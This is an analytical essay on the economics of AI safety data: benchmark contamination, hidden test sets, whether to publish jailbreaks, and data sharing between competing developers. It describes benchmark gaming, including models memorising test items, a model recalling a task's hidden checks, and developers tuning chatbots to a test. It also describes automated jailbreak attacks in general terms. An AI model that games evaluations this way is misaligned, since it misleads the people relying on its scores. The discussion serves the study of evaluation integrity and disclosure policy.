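| $1,000: people do both | 21 | 278 |
| $300: models write, people check | 156 | 977 |
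| $10: models do both | 2,066 | 2,403 |

When people do all the work, developers buy about a thirteenth of the optimal number of test cases. When models do all of it, developers buy 86 per cent of the optimal number. Each developer has to pay for its own computing, so the shortfall shrinks as running the tests becomes the main cost. In the middle scenario, where people and models split the work, developers still buy only about a sixth of the optimal number, because all of them can use a test case that one has checked, and each would prefer that another pay for the checking.

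The last row assumes that a model can check the cases reliably. This is plausible for an attack with a clear test of success, such as whether a chatbot revealed a discount code. It is much less plausible for medical advice in a language the model handles poorly, because it may mark its own mistakes as correct. Running a set of 2 million cases would also cost each developer over $200 million, so finding the few thousand that reveal something the others do not would save a lot of money.

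Records of real failures are the hardest data to replace. A model can write a thousand believable reports of coding agents deleting databases, and some might make good tests. But an insurer could not learn from them how often this happens or which safeguards were in place when it did. Someone has to notice each real failure, be willing to report it and get the facts right. A model can also turn one example of an attack into many, as Peng and colleagues showed, but someone has to report a new kind of attack before a model can produce variations of it.

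## When copying destroys the value of the data

In the five-developer example, a test case was worth the same to a developer whether one company had it or all five did. Many other safety data are also non-rival, but their value depends on who else has them.

Copying can destroy the value of safety data in three ways. An evaluation item measures very little once models have trained on it. If a jailbreak reaches attackers, they can use it to do harm that the developer would not. A jailbreak also loses most of its value once the developer fixes the weakness it exploits, although by then it has served its purpose.

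### How training on a test inflates the score

Suppose a chatbot handles 70 per cent of medical safety questions properly. If it has also memorised the approved answers to 40 per cent of a test's items, it passes all of those and 70 per cent of the rest, and scores 82 per cent. A rival that handles only 60 per cent of questions properly but has memorised 80 per cent of the items scores 92 per cent. The worse chatbot gets the higher score, but its memorised answers don't help patients who phrase their questions differently from the test.

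Training on test items can also improve a model's behaviour, since they would make reasonable training data. But the score then exaggerates the improvement, because the model improves more on items it has seen than on new ones.

This contamination does not require cheating. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four common routes: developers collect the test's own files along with the rest of the web, collect blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the items, fine-tune models on question sets that contain similar items, or deliberately train on the test.

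*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured contamination in four base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. It gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a test, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other items from the same test. An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any options and the reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, including a spelling mistake in one of them. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9 per cent.

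| Model | Average score on 20 tests | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last. It probably overcorrects, because a model might have solved some of the leaked items anyway. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100 to under 4, which is too low to be a fair estimate of its programming ability. On the other hand, the method misses items that a model learned from but cannot recite.

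Recall can also make behaviour worse. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test for AI agents, asks for a harmony in the style of Bach without specifying vocal ranges. *Benchleaking* reports that when Kimi K3.1 Pro was asked to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the task's hidden checks use. In an earlier study that the paper replicated, the model kept applying such remembered rules even after the task was edited to contradict them.

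### A test that wore out in eighteen months

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, shows how much expert work can lose its value this way. OpenAI built it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks, about 5,100 reviews in total. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

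OpenAI gave two reasons. First, 59.4 per cent of the 138 tasks it audited had serious flaws, mostly checks that reject correct solutions. It had audited tasks that one of its models did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each task. Second, three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could each reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI tested this by having GPT-5 question each model for up to 15 turns per task. For one task, Google's model did so when given only the task's identification number.

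Unfair tasks and contamination reinforce each other. Some tasks require a particular name that the description never mentions, so a capable programmer fails while a model that has memorized the original fix passes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. As models come to solve all the fair tasks, differences in their scores increasingly depend on what they saw in training. OpenAI concluded that this was already happening, though it did not estimate how many points contamination had added.

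OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found less contamination. It later estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

The evidence on safety tests is harder to interpret. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models, which screen prompts before a chatbot answers them. All ten did worse on 145 newly written prompts than on prompts from published collections. One model's accuracy fell from 91.0 to 33.8 per cent, while another's fell by only 6.5 points. Contamination may explain part of the gap, but many of the new prompts also disguised harmful requests as ordinary business or research. Separating the two causes would require new prompts written in the same style as the published ones.

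Contamination also hurts people who never see the items. In the earlier example of a clinic choosing a chatbot, a fully reliable safety test was worth $40,000. The test is worth $20,000 if contamination lets half of all unsafe chatbots pass, and nothing if it lets them all pass.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put this into a model. An item's power to distinguish between AI systems is

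φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the capability of the best systems, and z is the item's exposure, from 0 to 1. The function φ is highest when difficulty matches capability. Secrecy keeps z low, but it can't stop c from rising, so even a perfectly secret test eventually becomes too easy. Esposito and Zhang argue that replacements cost more each time because fewer people can write harder items.

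That argument is strongest for tests that rank models. If all chatbots pass an item about stopping prescribed medicine, the item no longer helps anyone choose between them, but the clinic still wants to know that they pass. An easy safety item can therefore stay useful for years, as long as the models have not memorised it.

### Repeated scoring uses up a hidden test

Hiding the items does not fully protect them, because each score reveals something about them. Suppose a developer submits 100 versions of a chatbot to a hidden test of 1,000 items. Every version would pass 80 per cent of all possible items, but its score on these 1,000 depends partly on luck. The best of the 100 will typically score about 83 per cent. The developer can make 100 variations of that version and repeat the process, gradually fitting the chatbot to items that nobody at the company has read.

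*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to answer many such queries safely. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's score on data the developer already has with its score on the hidden set. If the two are close, the developer gets back the score on its own data, which it could have calculated itself, so it learns only that the two are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, such as one percentage point, the developer gets the hidden score with random noise added. The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold.

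Each large difference uses up one unit of a fixed budget, and the algorithm stops answering when the budget runs out. The number of queries it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. A developer can therefore use the test almost indefinitely to confirm its own results, but will soon exhaust the budget if it uses the test to search for a higher score.

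The formal guarantee is too conservative to use directly. The theorem requires about 5.5 million hidden items to answer 100 queries to within five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence and a budget of one. No safety test is nearly that large. Tighter calculations are possible, but a hidden test still has a limited life, which its owner can extend by revealing less in each answer.

### How AILuminate divides its prompts

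MLCommons drew the practice and official sets of its AILuminate benchmark at random from the same pool of prompts. A large gap between a chatbot's scores on the two is therefore a sign that its developer has overfitted to the practice set.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) reports that in version 1.0 anyone could download 10 per cent of the practice set, and the rest was available on request. The 1,200 downloadable prompts form a demo test with an open-source evaluator, the program that judges whether a response is acceptable. MLCommons' *Technical Users* also describes an online practice test that closely approximates the official one. Developers can use its results internally, but they can publish results under the MLCommons name only if they come from the official test, which uses secret prompts and a private evaluator.

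The official evaluator has to be secret as well. A developer with a copy could use it to filter out every response that the evaluator would reject, and so get a perfect score for a chatbot that isn't perfectly safe.

MLCommons also bars its suppliers from selling the same prompts to anyone else and stops developers from running the official test on demand. It keeps reserve prompts, which it can add to the official set to see whether chatbots do worse on new prompts than on old ones. A developer that breaks the rules, for example by tuning its chatbot to refuse the test's topics, risks a permanent ban.

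In version 1.0, MLCommons did not use canaries or search the internet for leaked prompts. Canaries are distinctive strings that help developers filter test items out of their training data and help testers detect models that have trained on them. OpenAI recommends both password protection and strict use of canaries for test sets posted online.

A bigger difficulty is that a developer may record the secret prompts when its chatbot answers them. The double-blind arrangement that Google DeepMind tested in August 2026 avoids this.

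### When keeping people out is efficient

Arrow argued for giving information away on the assumption that supplying it to another user costs nothing. Copying hidden test items also costs nothing, but it can reduce the value of everyone else's results. Suppose 100 clinics rely on a safety test that is worth $40,000 to each, and 20 developers would each gain $10,000 from training on its items. Releasing the items benefits the developers by $200,000. If it also lets half of all unsafe chatbots pass, the test loses half its value and the clinics lose $2 million. Keeping the items secret is therefore efficient in this example, even though they are non-rival.

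The scores, unlike the test items, should be free to everyone, because a clinic that reads a published grade doesn't make it less accurate for the next clinic. Developers can have separate practice items for training, although somebody then has to pay for two sets. The goods worth sharing widely are the practice items, the scores and access to the testing service.

Each official test run reveals a little about the hidden set, which makes the set less useful for later runs. A quota or a charge for repeated runs can therefore be efficient even if computing costs nothing. The charge should reflect how much the result reveals, and a pass or fail reveals much less than a separate score for each of AILuminate's 12 hazard categories.

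Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the items. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because it had the tasks and the checks, and it found serious flaws in most of the tasks it sampled. Similar flaws in a hidden test could go unnoticed for years. Esposito and Zhang propose keeping the live items private while publishing the procedures for writing, reviewing and scoring them, under independent governance. Auditors who do not build chatbots could also inspect the items under contract, and the owner could publish items when it retires them.

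Another reason to share a service is that it can adapt its jailbreak attempts to each chatbot and find weaknesses that a fixed list of attacks, whether public or secret, can miss. In a preliminary study for MLCommons by the company PRISM Eval, an automated tool raised the success rate of its attacks from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five rounds of adjustment. Attacks that worked on one system were often less effective on others.

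### Publishing a jailbreak

Publishing a jailbreak lets every developer with the same weakness fix it, but attackers can use the jailbreak until the developers do. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) see a similar risk in research on resisting attacks. They think some of it is safer unpublished, because attackers could learn from it how to defeat the defences, but they consider studies of how models work internally relatively unproblematic to publish.

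Economists have studied the same trade-off for software flaws. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that public disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Suppose a secret flaw does $1,000 of harm a day and would take 60 days to fix, for a total of $60,000. If disclosure cuts the repair time to 24 days, total harm falls only if daily harm stays below $2,500. Disclosure therefore helps when it speeds up repairs by a larger factor than it increases attacks.

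Publishing jailbreaks may often do more harm than good. An attacker may need some skill to use a published software flaw, but anyone can paste a prompt into a chatbot. Disclosure also speeds up the fix less, because a willing developer can update a filter quickly without public pressure.

Pressure matters more when a developer is slow. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled a public body that decides how long to keep a flaw secret while the software company works on a fix. The company usually takes longer than is best for society, because its customers bear part of the harm, and a shorter deadline makes it work faster. Private reporting with a publication date relies on this effect. The CERT Coordination Center, which passes reports of flaws to software companies, normally publishes them after 45 days. The threat of publication can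 speed up a fix by much of what immediate publication would, without giving attackers the flaw.

Attackers can learn about a flaw from its fix and target people who have not installed it. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that patching a previously unknown flaw led to a spike in attacks on computers. This is less of a problem for a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers, because one update protects all its users. The problem is worse for a model that people download, since the developer cannot update existing copies. But attackers can often retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, so a published jailbreak may add little to what they can already do.

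Chan and colleagues cite Shevlane and Dafoe's warning that analogies with fields such as software security may miss what is distinctive about AI. One difference is that a patch can remove a programming error completely, while defences like those in Peng and colleagues' study only make a jailbreak and its variations less likely to work.

### What a fixed jailbreak is still worth

Once a developer has fixed a weakness, the jailbreak that exploited it has little value to that developer as a discovery, though it is still useful for checking that the next model has not brought the weakness back. It is just as valuable as before to a second developer with the same weakness and to people attacking that developer's chatbot. Publishing the jailbreak as soon as the first developer has fixed the weakness could therefore leave the second one exposed.

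For this reason, the order of disclosure matters. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard reports for AI flaws, legal protection for researchers who find them in good faith, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone it affects. Recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the shared system would do it for them, and developers could fix a shared weakness before anyone publishes it. The system would also hold a collection of working attacks, which would be an attractive target for thieves.

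How widely to share safety data therefore depends on what a further recipient could do with them, and this can change over time.

| Data | First recipients | Later release |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples and practice items without working attacks | Everyone | Not needed |
| Official test items | The test's operator and independent auditors | Everyone, once the operator retires them |
| Test scores | Everyone | Not needed |
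| Unfixed jailbreak with limited harm, such as revealing a discount code | All affected developers | Everyone, after a fix or a deadline |
| Unfixed jailbreak with severe harm, such as help with biological weapons | All affected developers, and a government body if they do not act | Vetted researchers after a fix; the public gets a general description |
| Collection of fixed jailbreaks with limited harm | Everyone | Not needed |

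Vetting makes sense when researchers need the exact prompts and attackers could still adapt them. But it excludes people with no institution to vouch for them, such as some hobbyists who have found unusual attacks. For a jailbreak that can do only limited harm, the loss from excluding them may well outweigh the benefit of keeping the prompt from a few attackers.

Disclosure deadlines work least well for the most dangerous jailbreaks. A researcher can credibly threaten to publish a prompt that reveals discount codes, but should not publish one that helps someone make a biological weapon, no matter how slowly the developer responds. Pressure to fix such a dangerous jailbreak has to come from someone else, such as a regulator that can fine the developer or order it to restrict the model.

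## Why some holders release safety data and others keep them

Companies often keep safety data private even when wide release would do no harm. One reason is that competitors could use the data to make their own chatbots safer, which may attract some of the releasing company's customers.

### Firms that fear displacement

Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which this fear limits the trade in data. Each firm makes one product, and every unit it sells generates a unit of data, as when a self-driving car company records the miles its customers drive. A firm becomes more productive by learning from its own data and from other firms' data. Firms can sell their data to an intermediary, which bundles them and sells the bundle to everyone. But the more data a firm sells, the greater the chance that a newcomer takes over its product. In the main numerical example, a firm that sold all its data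 would survive for five years on average.

A firm sells data only until the revenue from selling a little more equals the cost of the added risk of losing its product to a new owner. In *Consumers should own their data*, Jones and Tonetti point out that society does not share this loss, because the knowledge of how to make the product survives under the new owner. Firms therefore sell less data than would be best for society.

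The outcome changes if customers own the data they generate. They do not mind which firm survives, so they sell data to every firm that will pay, though they hold some back to protect their privacy. They still sell slightly too little because firms' market power keeps the price of data low.

| Who controls the data | Share of data that other firms use | Yearly risk of displacement | Welfare relative to the optimum |
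|---|---|---|---|
| An ideal planner | 56% | 6.4% | 1 |
| Consumers | 49% | 4.8% | 0.995 |
| Firms | 13% | 0.3% | 0.925 |
| Firms, with data sales banned | 0 | 0 | 0.396 |

A figure of 0.925 means that people are as well off as they would be at the optimum with 7.5 per cent less to consume. Jones and Tonetti tried many other values for the risk of displacement and the importance of privacy. People were usually better off when consumers owned the data, and where ownership by firms was better, the difference was less than 1 per cent.

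Jones and Tonetti's mechanism fits safety data better than their numbers do, and they offer the numbers only as an illustration. Their example implies about 87,000 firms. Doubling a firm's data raises its output by only about 4 per cent, but learning from tens of thousands of other firms doubles its data many times over. If five AI developers pooled equal collections, each would have five times as much data, which on the same assumption would raise its output by about 10 per cent. The huge loss from banning data sales in the example is therefore weak evidence about an industry with a few large developers.

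The model also treats data as a free by-product. This is true of a conversation in which a chatbot misbehaves, but a test set has to be written by people who are paid, and whoever pays them may commission less if they expect to share it. In slides for a 2020 talk, Jones and Tonetti listed this disincentive among the costs of forced sharing. They also raised the possibility of narrower mandates, such as one for airplane safety data after a crash. The crash has already generated those data, so requiring holders to share them discourages production less.

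Two other assumptions are that all data are equally useful to every firm and that the data become worthless after one period. A jailbreak may not stay useful much longer than that, but a good set of training examples can for years.

Consumer ownership is also hard to apply to safety data. A user could own the record of a conversation that went wrong, but annotators have normally sold their labels to the company that hired them. In the model, consumers use their data rights well because they cannot promise any firm exclusive access. But an owner who sells a working jailbreak to every interested buyer will sell it to fraudsters too, and the only harm from wide use that the model includes is loss of privacy.

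### A competitive loss in the five-developer example

The earlier example of five developers can show how strong the fear of helping rivals must be to stop sharing. Each developer gains 10√X million dollars from X thousand test cases, and each thousand cases costs $1 million. Suppose a developer loses 10 cents for every dollar any rival gains.

A developer working alone still makes 25 thousand cases, because its private cases do not help its rivals. If it expects to share, each dollar it gains comes with a dollar of gain to each of its four rivals, which costs it 10 cents for each rival, or 40 cents in total. Its net gain from the pool is therefore only 6√X. The marginal benefit, 3/√X, equals the marginal cost of 1 at X = 9, so the five developers together make 9 thousand cases. If a developer loses 25 cents for each dollar a rival gains, its losses cancel out its own gain, and nobody contributes.

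The loss also affects whether developers share the data they already have. Suppose each of five developers has 25 thousand cases and no two cases are alike. A developer that releases its collection raises each of its four rivals' gains by about $20.7 million. If it loses 10 cents for every dollar its rivals gain, the release costs it $8.3 million, so it keeps the cases private. But if all five swap collections, each comes out about $37 million ahead.

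| Effect on a developer when a rival gains a dollar | Cases made if all expect to share (thousands) | Effect of releasing existing cases alone ($ million) | Effect on each of a five-way swap ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 25 cents | 0 | −20.7 | 0 |
| Loses 10 cents | 9 | −8.3 | 37 |
| None | 25 | 0 | 62 |
| Gains 10 cents | 49 | 8.3 | 87 |

A developer can benefit from a rival's safety data if the rival's accidents would hurt the whole industry, for instance by frightening customers or leading to strict new rules. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) calls this "Shared Downside" and lists it among five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. In the last row, it makes releasing data profitable even for a developer that gets nothing back. It does not remove free-riding, though, because the number of cases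 that would be best for the developers as a group also rises, to 1,225 thousand, and they still make only 4 per cent of that number.

Whether developers gain or lose from sharing safety data depends partly on what the data are used for. If one company's chatbot helped someone make a biological weapon, every developer would probably face new restrictions, so each has a reason to tell the others about jailbreaks that could lead to this. But some safety training data also make a chatbot more pleasant to use, which wins customers. Delaney and colleagues note that training on human feedback began as a safety technique and also made AI systems more helpful, and that publishing this kind of research can put a company at a commercial disadvantage. Developers may therefore be least willing to share the safety data that do most to attract customers.

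### Swaps between competitors

*Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) models two firms that can swap all their data before competing for customers. Data reduce a firm's costs, with diminishing returns, and the firms swap if both expect higher profits. A firm gains more from the swap if its rival has a lot of data. It also gains more if the two products are less alike, because the rival's lower costs then take less business from it. Harder learning tasks also favour sharing, because additional data stay useful for longer.

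Suppose the firms compete by choosing how much to sell, their products are moderately close substitutes (γ = 0.5), and doubling the data halves the part of costs that better training could remove. Tsoy and Konstantinov's condition then implies that the firm with more data will agree to a swap only if the other holds more than a third of their combined data. A developer with 60,000 training examples would swap with one that has 40,000, but a developer with 80,000 would refuse to swap with one that has 20,000. If the products are almost identical, the threshold rises to about 41 per cent, or to nearly 50 per cent if the firms compete on price instead of quantity.

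When firms can share part of their data, the smaller firm hands over all of its data and the larger one decides how much to give in return. Under the same assumptions, a firm with 100,000 examples would give one with 10,000 only about 200. Those 200 examples still reduce the small firm's costs about twice as much as the 10,000 reduce the large firm's, but they do little for people who use the small firm's chatbot. If attackers look for the chatbot with the weakest safeguards, this kind of bargain barely narrows the most important gap.

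Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, study firms that compete directly on the quality of their models. Customers are more likely to visit a firm with a better model, and more likely to buy once there. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that as long as no firm has all the data, some further exchange can make at least one firm better off and none worse off.

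One proposed contract would raise every firm's success rate by the same percentage. The firm with the most data receives everyone else's, and each smaller firm receives just enough to match the largest firm's percentage gain. For example, if the extra data raise the largest firm's success rate from 60 to 66 per cent, a firm with a 40 per cent success rate gets enough data to reach 44 per cent. Their relative market shares stay the same, so neither loses customers to the other. In tests that divided 20,000 hotel-booking records among two to ten imaginary firms, profits rose by 8 to 68 per cent. The gains were larger when predictions were harder and the firms held similar amounts of data.

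A firm in such a scheme might declare less data than it has, because it can still use what it hides while its rivals receive less. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that, under their contract, a firm gains nothing by hiding data if extra data have diminishing returns. The hotel data did not meet that condition exactly, but a single firm could gain at most 0.04 per cent by hiding records, or 1.4 per cent if another firm was hiding records too.

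This proof assumes that all records are equally valuable. Jailbreaks vary widely in value, so a developer could submit 10,000 well-known ones, withhold its 20 best and still receive its full share. These models also take the firms' data as given, so they do not show whether firms that expect to swap would produce less. A swap also helps only those with something to offer in return, so a university group with no collection of its own would get nothing.

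### Results that embarrass their owner

Evaluation results give competitors little to copy, but they can show customers that a product is unsafe. Economists have an argument that companies will publish them anyway, because buyers will treat a seller's silence as bad news (Grossman 1981, *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*; Milgrom 1981, *Good News and Bad News*).

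Suppose five developers' chatbots pass 95, 85, 75, 65 and 55 per cent of a safety test, and buyers know these scores but not which chatbot earned which. If nobody publishes, buyers assume that each chatbot passes the average, 75 per cent, so the two best developers gain by publishing. Buyers then assume an average of 65 per cent for the remaining three, so the developer with 75 publishes as well. The average of the last two is 60, so the developer with 65 publishes. Only the worst developer is left, and buyers can work out its score even if it doesn't publish. This happens because developers can prove their scores. In Akerlof's used-car market, good sellers leave because they cannot prove their quality.

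The argument requires buyers to know that a silent developer has a result to hide. Suppose each developer has a 50 per cent chance of having run the test, and buyers cannot tell which ones have. A silent developer may then not have tested, in which case its chatbot is average. Buyers should expect a silent developer's chatbot to score about 71 per cent, so developers with scores of 65 and 55 do better to stay silent. MLCommons unintentionally makes staying silent easier, because developers can take its online practice test in private and submit to the official test only if they do well.

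Buyers also have to understand the test. Askell and colleagues argue that buyers know little about how likely AI systems are to cause harm, and that they cannot directly judge the safety of a complex model, just as they cannot judge aircraft software. Buyers who have never heard of a test cannot infer anything from a missing score. Developers can exploit this by running several tests and publishing only the good results.

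Even well-informed buyers may not penalize a developer for withholding test results about harm to other people, such as pensioners who receive scam emails written by a chatbot. Withholding results is therefore most likely to count against a developer when the test concerns harm to its own customers and an independent body lists which products have taken it.

### Lawsuits, privacy and antitrust

A failure record can be used as evidence against its owner. For example, a company's log might show that staff learned in March that a chatbot was recommending the wrong doses and fixed the problem in June. A patient harmed in May could use that log in court. The company could publish a summary without dates, but other developers would then learn less about how long such failures last. Or it could discourage staff from recording failures, which would leave no data to share.

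Real conversations also contain personal information. If a reviewer needs two minutes to remove it from each conversation, preparing 100,000 conversations takes over 3,300 hours. Sharing then costs far more than a download, and the review may remove details that explain the failure. A company can share only what users have agreed to, which Tsoy and Konstantinov treat as an upper limit on the fraction of data a firm can offer. But Christopher Tonetti told the American Economic Association that a law forbidding all sharing would protect privacy "in a really costly way", because it would prevent wide use of a non-rival good.

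Holders may also worry that sharing safety data could breach competition law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without considering their benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that uncertainty about how courts and regulators would treat a collaboration can deter companies even when it is lawful. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators which kinds of safety coordination they permit. That December, the federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

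However, Felstead also argues that companies exchanging incident reports and attacking each other's models to find weaknesses are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and that courts would probably uphold most safety collaboration under the rule of reason. A 1993 law already guarantees this more lenient test for joint research contracts, and companies that notify the agencies can limit any damages to the actual harm instead of three times that amount. The risk is greater if companies share prices or release dates, or agree to pause development. Felstead favours a specific exemption for information about the risks of advanced AI, modelled on one that Congress passed for cybersecurity threats.

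Antitrust law may help explain why rivals do not exchange data privately. It does not explain why they do not publish the data, because a company that publishes on its own initiative has not made an agreement with anyone.

The five-developer example gives regulators a reason to examine agreements about future data. If each developer loses 10 cents for every dollar a rival gains, an agreement to pool all new test cases raises the developers' joint net gain from $25 million to $81 million. But each chatbot then benefits from 9,000 cases instead of 25,000, which makes the public less safe. If each developer loses 25 cents, the agreement leads them to stop making cases and leaves them jointly $125 million better off. A one-off swap of existing data avoids this problem, provided developers do not expect another swap next year.

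### Reasons to release data without payment

Some holders gain from giving data away. *Profiting from Voluntary Information Spillovers* (Harhoff, Henkel and von Hippel, 2003) examines firms that improve the equipment they use and reveal the improvements to everyone, including competitors. The firms can benefit if a manufacturer refines an improvement and sells it back to them in a better product.

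Similarly, a bank that finds a flaw in a chatbot it uses may want the developer to fix it. Suppose the fix would save the bank $100,000 but also improve the service of four rival banks, each of which would take $15,000 of business from it. The bank gains $40,000 by reporting the flaw. With ten such rivals, it would lose $50,000 by reporting and would do better to work around the flaw quietly. Savings like these give companies a reason to report failures that cost them money, but little reason to report failures that harm only outsiders.

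Academics release data for credit. In *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994), Dasgupta and David explain that researchers earn credit by being the first to publish a finding, so they have to disclose it to be rewarded. This avoids Arrow's paradox, because nobody has to agree a price before seeing the finding. The credit also gives researchers a strong reason to release new datasets and describe new kinds of attack.

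Researchers get much less credit for maintaining a test than for creating one. A researcher who writes a 1,000-item test of medical advice can publish a paper about it and collect citations for years. Someone who later finds that 150 of the approved answers are wrong may get only a line of thanks, although correcting them could be worth more to users than another new test. Updating an old test, translating it and rerunning it on new models also earn little credit. Researchers competing to publish also have a reason to keep their raw data private until they have finished the papers they plan to base on it.

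Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, found similar motives among programmers who write free software. Contributors may earn their peers' respect and better job offers, and these rewards are larger when the people they want to impress can see who did what. A hobbyist who publishes an ingenious jailbreak can hope for both rewards, but an annotator who carefully labels 5,000 ordinary answers can expect neither. The annotator's work is anonymous, and an outsider would struggle to tell it from careless work. This explains why companies generally have to pay for labels but can sometimes get attacks for free.

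Companies also care about their reputations. Delaney and colleagues suggest that an AI company known for safety can more easily attract staff and customers, and that safety research can also help it comply with regulations and make its products more useful. They classified 80 papers on developing AI safely that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about making better use of human feedback, which also improves the product. Nine were about safety evaluations, one was about building small models designed to misbehave so that researchers can test remedies on them, and none were about the risks of AI systems interacting with each other. Delaney and colleagues doubted that companies would gain much more incentive to work on these last two topics. The count excludes datasets and anything the companies kept private, but it fits the view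 that firms publish more where safety and usefulness overlap.

A company that values its reputation for safety has reason to release data that make it look careful, such as a large training set or a high score. A list of near misses might teach other developers more, but a journalist could easily turn it into a story about an unsafe product. A testing company that publishes attacks to advertise its services has a different bias, because it will probably keep the newest ones for paying clients.

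Finally, a developer can gain by writing an evaluation set that buyers and regulators adopt, because competitors then have to work on the hazards it chose. The set has to be widely available to be adopted, so the developer has reason to publish practice items, documentation and scoring software. Unlike an academic, it also has reason to keep correcting and updating the set, because competitors could otherwise persuade buyers to switch to another one. But it is unlikely to choose hazards that its own models handle badly. A developer whose chatbot reliably refuses to help with fraud but gives poor medical advice would prefer the industry to adopt a test about fraud.

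## What has been contributed so far

If the arguments so far are right, people produce too little shared safety data and holders keep back much of what exists. This is hard to check because nobody can observe the optimal amount. In the five-developer example, a shared collection of 25 thousand test cases is 4 per cent of the optimum if each developer gains 10√X million dollars from X thousand cases. If each gains only 2√X million, 25 thousand is the optimum. Someone who can count the cases but doesn't know their value therefore can't tell whether there are too few.

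The evidence therefore has to be indirect. One sign of underprovision would be large private collections alongside small public ones, although a company has good reason to keep test items private if release would spoil them. Another would be several groups paying to produce the same data, unless they wanted to check each other's work. A well-known gap that nobody fills would also suggest underprovision, but only if the missing data would be worth more than they cost. Finally, if output rose when someone provided outside funding, that would show that the funding added data instead of merely displacing private spending. The extra data might still not be worth the money, since a grant can also pay for useless prompts.

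### Why a count of datasets proves little

Two catalogues show opposite trends in supply for 2024. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) lists 43 open safety datasets published in 2023 and 59 in 2024. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) lists 57 safety benchmarks released in 2023, followed by an 18 per cent fall in 2024 and a steeper fall in 2025. Totals depend heavily on what the cataloguer includes. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveys 210 benchmarks, counting work on ethics, privacy and resistance to attack as safety. Two-thirds of them do not specify which risks they uncover, so even a complete list would not show which hazards remain untested.

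The datasets in the SafetyPrompts catalogue also range in size from 40 prompts to 21.5 million. A program generated the prompts in the largest one from answers to an international survey about values. Röttger's *A Living Catalogue of Open Datasets for LLM Safety* (2025), the website that accompanies the review, lists six datasets from 2024 that came from a single paper.

Of the 59 datasets published in 2024, 34 took some or all of their items from older ones. Reuse saves money, but it can spread flaws. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is a common source. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that over 45 per cent of its items are nearly identical to others in the set. Two later test sets, JailbreakBench and SG-Bench, include items sampled from AdvBench. A model that has learned to refuse one of these requests may therefore get credit for it many times across the three tests.

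Separate safety datasets overlap only partly. *ExpGuard* (2026) compared the prompts in a new safety dataset with those in three established ones, counting a prompt as a repeat if its similarity to any older prompt was above 0.9. The overlap was about 5 per cent with WildGuardMix, 6 per cent with SALAD-Bench and 19 per cent with BeaverTails. The overlap with BeaverTails is higher because both datasets drew on the same earlier collection. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grouped the prompts in five open benchmarks by meaning and found that they emphasise different harms, such as privacy in one and self-harm in another.

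Both results are evidence against the idea that public research groups mostly repeat each other's work. But neither method would reliably detect when two groups pay to test the same weakness in different words, for example with "Can I double my dose?" and "Is it safe to take two tablets when the label recommends one?" And no one outside the companies can measure how much their private datasets overlap.

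### Open test sets

Röttger and colleagues began with 44 datasets they already knew about, added 51 that other researchers and practitioners suggested, and found 49 more by following references. To be included, a dataset had to consist of text, concern the safety of language models, and be available on GitHub or Hugging Face. The 144 datasets appeared between June 2018 and December 2024, and 112 of them are for evaluation only.

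Nine of the datasets appeared before 2021, 16 in 2021 and 17 in 2022. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the number rose to 43 in 2023. This doesn't show what funding alone would do, because public attention and commercial demand were growing at the same time.

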